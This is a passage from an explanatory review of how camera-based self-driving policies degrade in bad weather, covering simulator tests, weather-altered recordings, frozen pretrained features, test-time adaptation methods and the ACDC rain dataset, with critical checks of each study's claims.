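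| CILRS success rate (%) | Training town and weather | New weather | New town | New town and new weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty streets | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular traffic | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense traffic | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

The largest loss from new weather alone was 6 points, in regular traffic. On the empty streets of the new town, the policy did far better in new weather (90%) than in familiar weather (66%), probably because the two test conditions were easier to drive in than some of the four training conditions.

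Codevilla and colleagues repeated each test three times because the simulator is not fully repeatable. Results usually varied little between repeats, but much more when the network was retrained. They trained the same network on the same data twelve times, changing only the random seed, and report that the success rate could change by up to 42% in dense traffic, 26% in regular traffic and 23% on empty streets. Starting from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs reduced these figures to 38%, 12% and 4%. A loss of 6 points in new weather is therefore a result for one trained network, and another trained on the same recordings might lose much more or nothing.

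The seed also affected how the policy failed. In dense traffic in the new town and weather, one network often hit other vehicles. Another, trained the same way except for its seed, kept stopping when there was no danger and ran out of time.

When Codevilla and colleagues increased the training data from 10 to 100 hours, all from the same town, success on empty streets in the new town and weather fell from 91% to 55%. The car ran out of time in 42% of the episodes. The recordings contain many cars waiting at red lights, so a network can learn that a stationary car should stay stationary. The researchers call this the inertia problem and found it became more common with more data. It is a shortcut of the kind described earlier, with the car's own speed as the misleading cue.

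Some recent work routinely repeats training. *MOVER* (2026) reports closed-loop results for three training seeds, each on 220 routes. One system it tested completed 78% of the routes. At that rate, the choice of routes alone gives a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so small differences between systems are weak evidence that one is better, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

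### Planning for the worst of several models

If identically trained networks behave differently in new conditions, their disagreement could serve as a warning. Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, trained several models on the same expert driving. Each model gives any proposed path y a score, log q(y | x), for how likely an expert would be to drive it in scene x. The car then chooses

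the path y with the highest value of min over k of log q_k(y | x),

where k runs over the models. In other words, it judges each path by the model that likes it least.

Suppose three models score "keep going" at −1, −1 and −12, and "slow down" at −5, −5 and −6, where a higher score is better. The average scores are −4.7 and −5.3, so a car that chooses the action with the best average keeps going. The worst scores are −12 and −6, so a car that chooses the action with the better worst score slows down.

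The team trained the models in CARLA's Town 1 and tested them on roundabouts, hills and turns that were not right angles, none of which occur there. A single model succeeded in 20% of drives on roundabouts, 70% on hills and 74% on the unusual turns. Combining models by averaging gave 38%, 98% and 84%, and combining them by worst-case planning gave 42%, 88% and 87%. The results are noisy, with standard errors of 6 to 14 points, but both methods beat the single model on all three tasks. One earlier method that had solved nearly all of CARLA's standard tests succeeded in 8% of drives on the roundabouts.

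For each method, Filos and colleagues also collected 50 scenes that led to a crash and checked the models four seconds before the crash. Disagreement between the models was a useful warning, but a single model's own score was not. In an extended version, the car queries an expert when disagreement passes a threshold, then learns from the answer. Success rose as the expert supplied more demonstrations.

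None of these tests changed the weather. The method could fail in rain if all the models had learned the same shortcut from the same sunny recordings, because they would then predict the same wrong path. This is a realistic worry, since most of the accuracy loss that D'Amour and colleagues found under pixelation was common to all fifty of their networks.

### Changing one factor at a time

In CARLA's early splits, "new weather" is a single category. Mallak and Maalouf instead count how many of five factors differ from the training environment: scene (rural or urban), season, weather (dry, rain or snow), time of day, and other agents (cars or animals). In a k-factor test, exactly k of these factors differ. If there are several training environments, k is the number of differences from the nearest one.

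If every combination were possible, 8 conditions would differ from a baseline of rural roads, summer, dry weather, daylight and cars in one factor, 24 in two and 34 in three. Mallak and Maalouf tested 5, 7 and 3 of these, respectively.

The tests ran in VISTA, a simulator that builds its scenery from recorded drives. According to *VISTA 2.0* (2021), the simulator updates the car's position, finds the recorded frame taken nearest to it, projects that frame into 3D and redraws it from the car's new viewpoint. The policy therefore sees something close to real camera images but can still leave the recorded path. Each episode lasts up to 200 steps, or 6.7 seconds at 30 frames per second, and a policy succeeds if nothing, such as a crash, ends the episode early. The 100 episodes in each environment add up to about 11 minutes of driving at most.

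The average drops from changing one factor were:

| Change | Drop in success (%) |
|---|---|
| Rural to urban | 31.2 |
| Day to night | 31.0 |
| Summer to spring | 15.2 |
| Cars to animals | 10.3 |
| Summer to autumn | 9.6 |
| Dry to rain | 6.9 |

Mallak and Maalouf conclude that moderate rain is relatively benign, and that developers would gain most from collecting data at night and in cities.

They also compared types of network, all trained on 14 recordings of the baseline environment. A transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, performed best among the small networks trained from scratch. Other policies used frozen features, which are numerical descriptions of the image produced by a large pretrained network whose weights stay fixed. The three pretrained networks were DINO, which learned from images alone, and CLIP and BLIP-2, which learned from images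 with text.

| Policy | One change | Two changes | Three changes | Mean of all 15 tests | Delay per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% | 40.4% | about 7 ms |
| Small transformer | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% | 57.2% | 17 ms |
| Small transformer, 16 frames | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% | 49.2% | 17 ms |
| DINO features | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% | 84.0% | about 40 ms |
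| CLIP features | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% | 86.4% | about 67 ms |
| BLIP-2 features | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

A simple fully connected network did worst, with a mean of 36.9%. The small transformer fell from 100% in its training environment to 63%, 56% and 49%, with most of the drop coming from the first change. The 16-frame version succeeded in only 61.0% of episodes in its training environment, so its small drop to 60.5% after the first change is weak evidence about whether a memory of recent frames helps in bad weather.

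Using frozen features raised the mean by 27 to 31 points, far more than any other choice in the study. *See Less, Drive Better* (2026), a related paper, argues that these features still contain redundant information, because the description of each patch also summarises the whole scene.

The BLIP-2 policy, the best in the table, is too slow to drive a real car. It needs 2.4 seconds to process a frame, and a new frame arrives every 33 milliseconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second would cover 47 metres in the time BLIP-2 takes to process one frame, compared with 0.8 metres for DINO. In real time, the BLIP-2 policy could have made only two or three decisions per episode, so the simulator presumably waited for it. DINO's average success is 4.5 points lower, but it is much closer to being usable.

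### Checking the study's claims

The paper's summary says that policies with frozen features stay above 85% under three simultaneous changes, and the averages support this. A later passage gives a figure of about 85% under two or three changes, but DINO scored 81.9% at two. Some individual results were also much lower than the averages. The BLIP-2 policy averaged 89% at one change but succeeded in only 60.6% of episodes in a dry city by day.

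The rebound in the table suggests that three changes were not necessarily harder than two. Each of the three-change environments is a two-change environment with animals instead of cars, and this swap barely affected the BLIP-2 policy. In a snowy winter, for example, it scored 99.1% with cars and 98.7% with animals. Nobody tested these policies on a rainy city night, which also differs from the baseline in three factors.

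A small transformer trained on five snowy winter recordings scored 98% when one factor changed, while one trained on five summer recordings scored 65%. Mallak and Maalouf infer that exposure to snow teaches a policy to cope with isolated changes. But only one of the 16 environments in their detailed results differs from the snowy one in a single factor, and again it has animals instead of cars. The summer policy's one-change tests included night and the city. If the researchers used the same environments for both policies, the 98% and the 65% come from tests of very different difficulty. Averaged over all tests, the snow policy scored 50.9%, slightly below the summer policy's 52.4%.

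The benefit of more data is also smaller than the paper reports. Increasing the number of summer recordings from 5 to 14 raised the result from 52.4% to 57.2%, a gain of 4.8 points. The paper's figure of 11.8 points compares 5 spring recordings with 14 summer recordings.

The claim that effects do not add up has better support, although the reason is uncertain. City driving and night driving each lowered performance by about 31%, but together they lowered it by 28.6% rather than 62%. Changing from spring to summer and from day to night lowered it by 81%, more than the sum of their separate effects. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting makes edges easier to see at night, but the results of the BLIP-2 policy trained only on the rural baseline point to another possible explanation.

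| Success in the city in summer (%) | With cars | With animals |
|---|---|---|
| Dry, day | 60.6 | 63.6 |
| Rain, day | 80.7 | 84.8 |
| Dry, night | 84.8 | 86.0 |

This policy drove worst in the dry city by day, and scored about 20 points higher in either rain or darkness. With 100 episodes per environment, gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance. Strong shadows between buildings might be one reason, and the dry daytime recordings may also have come from more difficult streets. VISTA replays recorded drives, so unless the same streets were recorded in both kinds of weather, a comparison between them also includes any difference between the streets.

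### Why the rain result was so mild

Both rainy environments in the study are in the city, so policies trained on the rural baseline never faced rain as the only change. In the detailed results, only one test differs from training by rain alone. In that test, a BLIP-2 policy trained on three environments, including the dry city by day, drove in the rainy city and succeeded in 93.1% of episodes. That is 6.9 points short of 100, which matches the drop that Mallak and Maalouf report for rain.

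The 7% figure seems to apply to the slowest and most robust type of network, trained on a wider range of conditions than the baseline. A small network trained from scratch on sunny rural roads might lose much more in rain. BLIP-2's pretraining images probably also included many wet streets.

The rain was "moderate", with no rate given in millimetres per hour. VISTA uses a kinematic model, which calculates the car's position from its speed and steering without any forces, so tyres have the same grip on wet and dry roads. The test therefore leaves out the longer braking distances on wet roads and the larger gap between cars that they require.

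A score of 93% is high only for a very short drive. If 6.9% of 6.7-second episodes fail and the risk is constant, the car fails about once every 93 seconds. The same calculation for a 31% drop at night gives one failure every 18 seconds. Night may well remain harder than rain in longer tests, but neither result is close to good enough for a public road.

### Restoring what the camera lost

The policies above may have failed because they could not use the information in the camera image, or because the image no longer contained the information they needed. Guo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Adding Thermal Awareness to Visual Systems in Real-Time via Distilled Diffusion Models*, separated these explanations by changing only the policy's input. They tested a CILRS policy, the type that Codevilla and colleagues developed, in CARLA in dense fog and night glare. A second network, FusionProxy,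 combined the camera image with a thermal-like image in which people and vehicles stand out. Its output was an ordinary colour image, so the policy needed no retraining.

The policy succeeded in 52.4% of drives with the camera alone and 86.5% with the combined image, while the collision figure fell from 32.0 to 3.5. Since the policy was identical in both tests, it must still have been able to drive in fog and glare when the road users were visible in its input.

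A real thermal camera probably would not produce a gain of the same size. CARLA has no physical model of infrared, so the researchers made the thermal-like image from the simulator's labels of what each pixel shows. A pedestrian is visible in such an image however thick the fog. The paper's appendix is also inconsistent with its main text. The appendix gives 96.5% for fog, against the same 52.4% without help, and describes Town 2 as the policy's training town, while the main text describes it as unseen. The benefit is large in both versions.

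On one set of real infrared images, the combined image raised a fixed object detector's score from 58.2 to 75.2, which gives the approach some support. However, that test involved no driving, and the closed-loop test did not include rain.

Better information doesn't help a policy that has never learned the right response. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tested seven recent driving models in CARLA on pairs of routes that had the same location and traffic but differed in one thing. Success fell by 22.8% on average. One model, PlanT 2.0, receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it makes no perception errors, but its success rate still fell from 85% to 58%. When the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, the model's score dropped from 100 to 0.

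Among the four strongest models, the average loss was 7% when an unfamiliar-looking object required the car to slow down or stop. It was 34% when the car had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, and 54% when it had to do something it had rarely or never seen in training, such as wait at a fully blocked road. If the same pattern holds for weather, driving in CARLA's rain tests only the easier part of wet-weather driving, because by default the rain doesn't change what the car should do.

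### From causes to failure rates

The best argument for simulators is that they can test a policy on pairs of routes that differ only in weather. If the street, the traffic and the policy stay the same, the weather caused any consistent difference in the results. Real roads almost never allow such a comparison. Even in a simulator, researchers have to set it up deliberately, and the odd results for the dry city in VISTA suggest that other differences can distort the comparison.

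Simulator experiments can show that rain causes failures without showing how often a real car would fail in it. Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation and call robustness in CARLA necessary but not sufficient for robustness on real roads. A failure rate also depends on where and when people drive. The BLIP-2 policy's mean success rate of 88.5% gives equal weight to 15 environments, from a rainy city to a snowy road with animals. If a car with this policy spent 80% of its time in a dry city by day and 20% in a rainy one, its success rate would be 65%. On rural roads, with 80% of its time in autumn daylight and 20% on summer nights, it would be 96%.

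The tests are also far too short to measure rare failures. Even if a policy completed all 100 episodes in one of the VISTA environments, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate would be 3% per episode, or one failure every 3.7 minutes. Researchers could lower that limit by running a simulator for millions of kilometres, but the result would apply to real roads only to the extent that the simulated rain, tyres and drivers behaved like real ones.

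## Experiments on recorded drives with the weather altered

Recordings of real streets look more realistic than CARLA, but a planner may score low on rainy recordings because the roads are unfamiliar, not because of the rain. Wang and colleagues' *The Constant Eye* introduces the benchmark navdream to separate these two explanations. It shows a driving system the same recorded street in different weather and light.

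In the earlier factorisation, P(A, G) = P(A | G) P(G), navdream keeps the geometry G of every scene and changes only P(A | G), its appearance given that geometry. If the editing hasn't moved anything, the right path is the same in every version, so any fall in the score comes from the new appearance.

### One street in ten styles

Wang and colleagues took 2,304 scenes from NAVSIM, a dataset of real city driving that leaves out trivial situations such as standing still. They used Flux, an image generator, to redraw each scene in ten styles. Three styles change the weather (heavy rain, heavy snow and light dust) and three change the light (dawn, dusk and dappled shade). The other four imitate motion blur, digital noise, a faded photograph and a toy-like video game. For heavy rain, they prompted Flux for dense raindrops, slippery ground with splashes, and a slightly blurred background.

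Each planner proposes a path for the next four seconds, which receives a score called EPDMS:

score = (product of the penalty terms) × (weighted average of the other terms).

The penalty terms cover at-fault collisions, leaving the drivable area, driving in the wrong direction and ignoring traffic lights. These terms are multiplied together, so a zero on any one makes the whole score zero. The other terms cover progress, lane keeping, comfort and the time left before a possible collision. The score ignores a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene.

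Of the three planners, LTF calculates one path directly, DiffusionDrive adds noise to 20 typical paths and refines them, and GTRS-Dense scores a large fixed set of candidate paths and picks the best. The table shows each planner's score on the original images, its score on images altered to styles absent from its training, and the percentage drop.

| Planner | Ordinary training | Domain randomisation | Frozen DINOv3 features |
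|---|---|---|---|
| LTF | 84.5 → 76.0 (10.1%) | 85.2 → 81.9 (3.8%) | 85.7 → 84.8 (1.0%) |
| DiffusionDrive | 87.3 → 80.4 (7.9%) | 86.6 → 82.0 (5.3%) | 87.3 → 86.7 (0.7%) |
| GTRS-Dense | 87.9 → 82.9 (5.8%) | 87.9 → 85.2 (3.1%) | 87.8 → 87.2 (0.7%) |

LTF's 10% drop represents a large increase in serious errors, because most of the original scenes were easy for it. With ordinary training, the points it lost for at-fault collisions rose from 2.2 to 5.3 out of 100, and those for leaving the drivable area rose from 7.6 to 12.5. GTRS-Dense mainly became slower, and its progress fell from 81.8 to 75.9. Some of that slowing might be right in real rain, but navdream counts it as a fault because only the picture has changed.

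The same paper also reports tests of the three planners on 244 difficult real scenes in their original appearance. With ordinary training, they scored 68.9, 68.2 and 76.5, lower than their 76.0, 80.4 and 82.9 on ordinary scenes in unfamiliar styles. This rough comparison suggests that difficult roads lowered scores more than unfamiliar appearance did. Frozen features removed nearly all of the loss from appearance, but raised scores on the difficult scenes by only 2 to 4 points.

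### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation adds artificially varied conditions to the training data. Wang and colleagues trained the planners on the ordinary recordings plus 40% of the navdream scenes in five of the ten styles. They tested the planners on the other 60% of scenes, in the other five styles.

Each altered image keeps the original image's path as the correct answer. Suppose a network has learned to brake for dark patches on the road. When the same street appears at dusk or under snow, the patches change even though the correct path is the same, so the network makes errors. Training then shifts it towards cues that work in every style, such as the outline of a vehicle, just as enough rainy images favoured the obstacle rule in the earlier braking example.

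Domain randomisation corrects only the shortcuts that the chosen styles expose. If none of the styles puts reflections on the road, a network can still mistake a reflected headlight for a vehicle. This may be why drops of 3.1 to 5.3% remained in the unseen styles.

### Frozen features

The other remedy uses DINOv3, a newer version of the DINO network described earlier, to replace the part of the driving network that processes images. The training images stay the same. DINOv3 divides the camera image into a grid and describes each cell with a long list of numbers. A small adapter shortens these lists, and the planner uses the shortened lists to produce a path. Training changes only the adapter and the planner.

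This helps if DINOv3 produces similar features for a kerb in sun and in snow. Wang and colleagues compared its features for one scene across all the styles and found that those for the same spot stayed close together, while those from GTRS-Dense's original image network were much more scattered. A planner that has learned how to respond to DINOv3's features for a kerb in sun can therefore often respond the same way in snow. Mallak and Maalouf found a similar advantage for frozen features in closed-loop driving.

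Freezing the network prevents training from making its description more dependent on visual shortcuts, but the planner can still exploit cues already in that description. If the description includes how dark the road is, for example, the planner can learn to brake for darkness. Wang and colleagues' claim that freezing prevents the planner from exploiting visual shortcuts is therefore too strong.

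The comparison with domain randomisation is also uneven, because DINOv3 is much larger than the image networks it replaced and had far more training data. The styles were new to the planner, but DINOv3's training data may have included them, as with other large pretrained networks. Size seems to matter too, since LTF's drop was 2.2% with a smaller version of DINOv3, compared with 1.0% with the larger one.

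### Why fine-tuning lost much of the gain

Engineers often fine-tune a pretrained network by continuing to train all of its weights on the new task. Wang and colleagues tried this with LTF and the smaller DINOv3. The fine-tuned and frozen versions both scored 86.4 on the original images. In the unseen styles, the fine-tuned version's score fell 7.5% to 79.9, while the frozen version's fell 2.2% to 84.5. A developer who tested only on ordinary images would have missed this difference. On a larger set of ordinary scenes, the fine-tuned version scored slightly higher than the frozen one, 86.8 to 86.4.

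*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) offers an explanation for why a fine-tuned network can do poorly in unfamiliar conditions. When fine-tuning starts, the pretrained network already produces good descriptions of images, but the new part that turns them into answers is still poor. Training reduces the error by changing both at once. This alters the descriptions of images like those in the training data much more than those of other images. The new part is fitted to the altered descriptions, so it is poorly matched to the descriptions of images from an unfamiliar condition.

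The paper's solution is to train the new part first, with the pretrained network frozen, and then fine-tune everything. This makes the early errors in fine-tuning smaller, so they distort the descriptions less. Accuracy improved in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, though the tests were on image classification, not driving.

### What altered recordings leave out

None of the navdream results is for rain alone. Each altered score averages five styles, which Wang and colleagues don't report separately. If heavy rain was one of the five styles they used for domain randomisation, the averages in the table exclude it.

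Editing can also make the test easier than driving in real rain. Flux starts from a clear photograph in which every pedestrian is visible, and the benchmark requires it to keep them in place. In a real downpour, drops on the lens may hide a pedestrian completely. Editing errors can instead make the test too hard. If Flux shifts a kerb by half a metre, a planner that follows the new kerb loses points for a sensible path.

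Keeping the geometry fixed isolates the effect of the altered weather, but a planner gets a full score in navdream's heavy rain for driving exactly as it would on the original dry road. The test is also open-loop.

### Learning during the drive

Both of these remedies are complete before the car leaves the factory. Test-time adaptation instead keeps updating the network while the car is driving, using unlabelled images.

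One common method comes from *Tent* (2020), which updates a trained network to minimise the entropy of its predictions. For a set of classes with predicted probabilities p, the entropy is

H = −Σ p log p.

Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread evenly and zero when one answer has all the probability. *Tent* changes only a few of the network's weights, the scale and shift values in its normalisation layers. These layers keep the network's internal signals within a steady range.

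Suppose a detector gives a 60% probability that a shape in the rain is a pedestrian, which corresponds to an entropy of 0.67. If an update raises the probability to 90%, the entropy falls to 0.33. That is an improvement if the shape is a pedestrian, but if it is a reflection, the car is now more likely to brake for nothing. If the detector had started at 40%, the same method would have pushed the probability down, perhaps until the car no longer planned for a real pedestrian. Entropy measures the network's confidence, not its accuracy, so the method relies on the network's first guesses in the rain being mostly correct. The impossibility theorem described earlier implies that unlabelled images alone could not establish this.

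The errors can also build up. Each update starts from weights that earlier updates have changed, so a wrong guess makes similar wrong guesses more likely later. *RDumb++* (2026) calls the end result entropy collapse, in which the network becomes overconfident and drifts towards degenerate predictions. A collapsed classifier may assign almost every image to the same few classes.

Short tests can miss the eventual failure of methods that keep adapting a network during use. *RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested such methods on sequences of 7.5 million photographs with artificial damage that changed gradually. All but one of the leading methods eventually did worse than a network that never adapted. ETA, one of the methods that did worse, had reached 43.8% accuracy on an earlier benchmark a tenth as long, where the unadapted network reached 18.0%. On the medium level of the new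 benchmark, ETA averaged 1.1%, against 17.3% without adaptation. Restoring the original weights after every 1,000 updates gave 38.9%.

Newer methods have not removed the problem. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tests several of them on the same benchmark. On its easiest level, a 2025 method called PALM averaged 1.6% accuracy, compared with 33.9% for the unadapted network. The paper's own method resets the network only when its predictions become unusually concentrated on a few classes, starting with the layers nearest the output. On the hardest level, one adaptation method reached 22.2% accuracy with these resets, compared with 15.4% with resets at fixed intervals. All of these tests used photographs of single objects, not driving scenes.

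### Adapting a whole driving system

Lower entropy in the part of a car that detects objects doesn't guarantee a better path. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, proposed a method called P²-TTA that also checks the planning. It minimises

L = L_perception + λ × L_planning.

The first part is the average entropy of the car's detections. The second part, L_planning, is the squared distance between where the car actually is and where the system would have expected it to be. At each new frame, the system recalculates this expected position from the previous frame. The standard setting is λ = 1, which adds the two parts without rescaling either.

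Each update then has four steps:

1. The system calculates new values for some of the weights in its normalisation layers. These make up about 0.01% of all the weights, going by the paper's own counts, although its summary gives 0.11%.
2. It limits each new value to within 0.005 of a moving average of recent values.
3. It recalculates the old prediction with the new values. If L_planning has fallen, it keeps them. Otherwise it restores the previous ones.
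4. It updates the moving average.

For example, suppose the system predicted that the car would move 6 metres between two frames, but it moved only 5. The squared error is 1. If the new weights would have predicted 5.6 metres, the error falls to 0.36 and the system accepts them. If they would have predicted 6.2 metres, the error rises to 1.44 and the system rejects them, even if the detections have become more confident.

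Fang and colleagues tested six driving models on recordings from nuScenes, a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore, after adding artificial damage to the images. They measured how much of the resulting loss the method recovered:

recovery = (error with damage − error after adaptation) / (error with damage − error on clean images).

| Damage to the images | Lost path accuracy recovered | Added collisions removed |
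|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Change in brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |

The paper did not test rain, and its headline results are for heavy random noise. Adaptation recovered 36.4% of the lost path accuracy and removed 30.0% of the added collisions, so most of the decline in performance remained. For UniAD, one of the six models, noise raised the average path error from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation lowered it to 1.25. Noise also raised the share of its planned paths that led to a collision from 0.29% to 0.95%. Adaptation lowered that share to 0.72%, about two and a half times the figure without noise.

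The 36.4% average overstates the recovery because it gives every model equal weight, including one that recovered 94.8% of a loss of only about 2 centimetres. The average for the other five is 24.7%.

Each part of the method contributes. On UniAD, using only L_planning with the full set of safeguards recovered 20.2% of the lost path accuracy but made collisions slightly more frequent than with no adaptation. Using only entropy removed 18.9% of the added collisions but recovered hardly any path accuracy. When Fang and colleagues used both but left out the acceptance test, collisions were again slightly more frequent than with no adaptation.

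The method also depends on accurate estimates of the car's position and heading. It worked well on UniAD with position errors of around 1 metre and heading errors of around 2 degrees. With errors of 4 metres and 10 degrees, it recovered none of the lost path accuracy.

### From recordings to the road

Most of these tests replay recordings, which gives P²-TTA an advantage it would not have on the road. In a recording, the car's actual position is where a human expert drove it, so L_planning pulls the model towards the expert's behaviour, one frame late. A car that drives itself would compare its old plan with the movement that plan produced. If it planned to drift left and then did so, the planned and actual positions would agree and L_planning would show no error.

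In a small closed-loop test, Fang and colleagues ran five driving models on ten simulated routes with heavy image noise. Adaptation raised the driving score of all five. For TransFuser++, the share of routes with a collision fell from 70% to 40%, close to the 30% on clean images. For SparseDriveV2, it stayed at 80%, compared with 20% on clean images. With only ten routes, each one counts for 10 percentage points. Where the researchers had tried several configurations of a model, they reported the one that scored best after adaptation, so the reported gains are probably too high.

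The recordings are too short to show long-term drift. A nuScenes scene lasts about 20 seconds, and the system restores its original weights at the end of each one. The system also showed no recovery in the first five frames of a scene, before adaptation had taken effect.

### A more cautious method for detecting objects

Another method limits adaptation to a few mixing values, one for each normalisation layer. It comes from Liao, Qi and colleagues, in *Improving Batch Normalization with Test-Time Adaptation for Robust Object Detection in Self-Driving*, published in 2026. A normalisation layer of this kind stores the mean μ_old and the spread of its signals from training, and uses them to rescale whatever comes in. In snow, the signals have a different mean, μ_new, so the old values no longer fit. The method, LearnableBN, uses a mixture,

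μ = (1 − φ) μ_old + φ μ_new,

and does the same for the spread. Adaptation adjusts only φ, separately for each layer, and leaves the network's ordinary weights alone.

The system chooses φ to minimise both entropy and the disagreement between overlapping boxes around the same object. It adapts in small steps, then in larger ones, and filters out images on which the two stages give very different predictions.

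Liao and colleagues tested this method on BEVFormer, a network that locates objects in 3D from camera images. The table compares the method with entropy minimisation alone, using a detection score where higher is better. They did not report snow or brightness results for entropy minimisation alone.

| Condition | No adaptation | Entropy minimisation alone | LearnableBN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low light | 0.321 | 0.207 | 0.367 |
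| Fog | 0.480 | 0.332 | 0.482 |
| Snow | 0.230 | – | 0.272 |
| Change in brightness | 0.491 | – | 0.484 |

LearnableBN helped most where the unadapted network did badly. In fog it made almost no difference, and after a change in brightness it made performance slightly worse. Entropy minimisation alone made BEVFormer much worse, but in the same paper it helped a different detector, MonoFlex, find pedestrians in fog, raising its score from 2.3 to 9.9 out of 100. The effect of adaptation depends on the network as well as the weather, so developers can't assume that a method that worked on one car will work on another.

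### Is a car that changes itself more predictable?

A network with fixed weights gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. Developers can test it before release and know that every car has the network they tested. If the network adapts as the car drives, its response to an image also depends on the images it processed earlier. Two identical cars could drive through different weather and then react differently to the same pedestrian. To reconstruct a crash, investigators would need a record of the weights at the time as well as the camera footage.

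The order in which an object detector adapts to different weather conditions can greatly affect its accuracy. In *KROMA*, Tian, Nayan and colleagues (2026) adapted detectors to recordings of real drives in rain, snow, fog and other weather. Their early tests showed that updates without labels could make a detector worse. They then supplied correct labels during adaptation and changed only the order of the conditions. With seven existing methods, a detector's accuracy in a given condition still differed from its own average by a mean of 9.7 percentage points, depending on the order. A car that had adapted to rain might therefore detect objects less well in rain after driving through snow.

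P²-TTA limits each update, but the weights can still drift gradually. The new weights must stay within 0.005 of the moving average, but the average can move by a fifth of that, or 0.001, at every update. At two updates a second, a weight could move by 0.04 in a 20-second scene and by 7.2 in an hour. The scale values in a normalisation layer typically start near 1, so the limit alone would not keep the network close to the version the developers tested. Regular resets would keep it close, because the car's behaviour could then depend only on what it had encountered since the last reset.

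Adaptation could still make the outcome of a drive more predictable, even if it makes individual outputs less so. If a fixed network fails badly in snow and an adapting one keeps most of its accuracy, the safety of a car using the adapting network varies less with the weather. The results so far only partly support this. P²-TTA reduced the average error in every condition in the table, but Fang and colleagues also found some scenes in which it made the path worse.

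Developers could monitor a car's model as it adapts and stop the updates if its performance dropped. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) proposes a statistical test for detecting such drops without labels, using the model's uncertainty as a substitute for its unknown errors. Entropy minimisation lowers that uncertainty whether or not the predictions improve, so the substitute may be least reliable when the model makes wrong predictions with low uncertainty.

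Tian and colleagues' method, KROMA, stores a separate version of the detector for each combination of weather, road type and lighting, and reuses it when that combination recurs. The variation with order fell to 3.0 points, and the detector lost no accuracy between visits to the same condition. Developers could make such versions in advance and test each one before release, but they would need labelled recordings of driving in the rain, which test-time adaptation is supposed to make unnecessary.

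## Measurements in real rain: datasets and test tracks

Researchers who want real rain have to find it or make it. In *ERF*, Yang, Zhang and Wang (2025) drove into large storms in Singapore whenever they began, with a camera behind the windscreen, then checked the rainfall at the nearest weather station. They made more than 30 recordings between July and December 2023, but only four showed rain as violent as they wanted.

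Ordinary driving datasets contain little bad weather. In a manual check of 10,000 labelled images from BDD100K, the ACDC dataset paper found only 1,346 that showed fog, night, rain or snow.

Rainy recordings often come from different places than sunny ones, and may come from a different season. Wet weather also keeps cyclists at home and slows traffic.

### The same streets in clear weather

*ACDC* (2021), a dataset from Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool, has 4,006 images taken in poor conditions, split about equally between fog, night, rain and snow. It pairs each one with a clear image of the same scene, which shows the same buildings and kerbs but different traffic. Annotators labelled the pixels of each poor-condition image by class, using the clear one to work out what blurred patches contained.

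Networks trained only on Cityscapes, the German street scenes shot in clear weather, did badly on ACDC's rain images. Five of them scored between 41.5% and 52.6% mIoU. One of the five, DeepLabv2, scored 65.1% on Cityscapes and 44.5% in the rain.

That drop of about 21 points comes from comparing German streets with different streets filmed by a different camera, not from the pairs, so it includes differences that the pairs should remove. Another result from *ACDC* suggests that those differences matter a great deal. Sakaridis and colleagues trained one type of network, DeepLabv3+, on several sets of images and tested each version on ACDC's rain images.

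| Training images | Score in ACDC's rain (mIoU, %) |
|---|---|
| Cityscapes, clear | 50.0 |
| ACDC, night | 55.6 |
| ACDC, fog | 63.5 |
| ACDC, snow | 69.3 |
| ACDC, rain | 73.5 |

Training on rain instead of clear Cityscapes images added 23.5 points. Training on snow added 19.3, about four fifths as much, without any images from the rain set. Part of the reason may be that snowy days also have grey skies and wet roads. The snow images also share a camera and a region with the rainy ones, and it is not possible to tell these explanations apart from the table. A cleaner test would score one network on both images in the same pairs, which is now possible because 1,503 of the clear partners have labels too.

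Adding bad-weather images to the training data did not make HRNet worse in clear weather. It scored 80.4% on Cityscapes after training on that dataset's clear-weather images alone, and 81.2% after training on both Cityscapes and ACDC. Joint training also raised its score across ACDC's four conditions from 35.3% to 74.8%.

### Clear-weather scores as a guide

Among the older networks, a better score in sun, on Cityscapes, often didn't mean a better score in rain. HRNet beat DeepLabv2 by about 15 points on Cityscapes but by only 0.3 points in ACDC's rain. This differs from the pattern Miller and colleagues found for many image changes, where models that scored better on the original images also scored better on the changed ones.

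Pretraining seems to matter more. *FRIEREN* (2025) reports a network that scored 81.9% on Cityscapes, close to HRNet's 80.4%. Without any training on bad weather, it scored 61.9% across ACDC's conditions, about 27 points more than HRNet. Further training on unlabelled ACDC images raised its ACDC score to 66.1%.

The most recent methods lose less in rain. *Spectral Invariant Fusion and Refinement for Domain Generalized Semantic Segmentation* (2026) uses frozen features from CLIP and DINOv2 and trains the rest of the network on Cityscapes alone. It scored 74.2% on ACDC's rain images, and FADA, a 2024 method in the same comparison, scored 75.0%. In 2021, a network needed labelled bad-weather images from ACDC to do about as well. Night is still much harder, and the 2026 method scored 57.9% on it. The images used to pretrain CLIP and DINOv2 probably included wet streets, as with other large pretrained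 networks.

Methods that also train on unlabelled bad-weather images have improved too. In the original ACDC tests, the best of eight such methods scored 45.7% across the four conditions, below the 47.1% that the same type of network reached with just 100 labelled images. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reached 75.7% in *ICM*. Their method copies patches that the network classifies confidently over patches of the same class that it classifies less confidently, such as a rain-soaked stretch of pavement. It then trains the network to give the same answer as it did before the patches were replaced.

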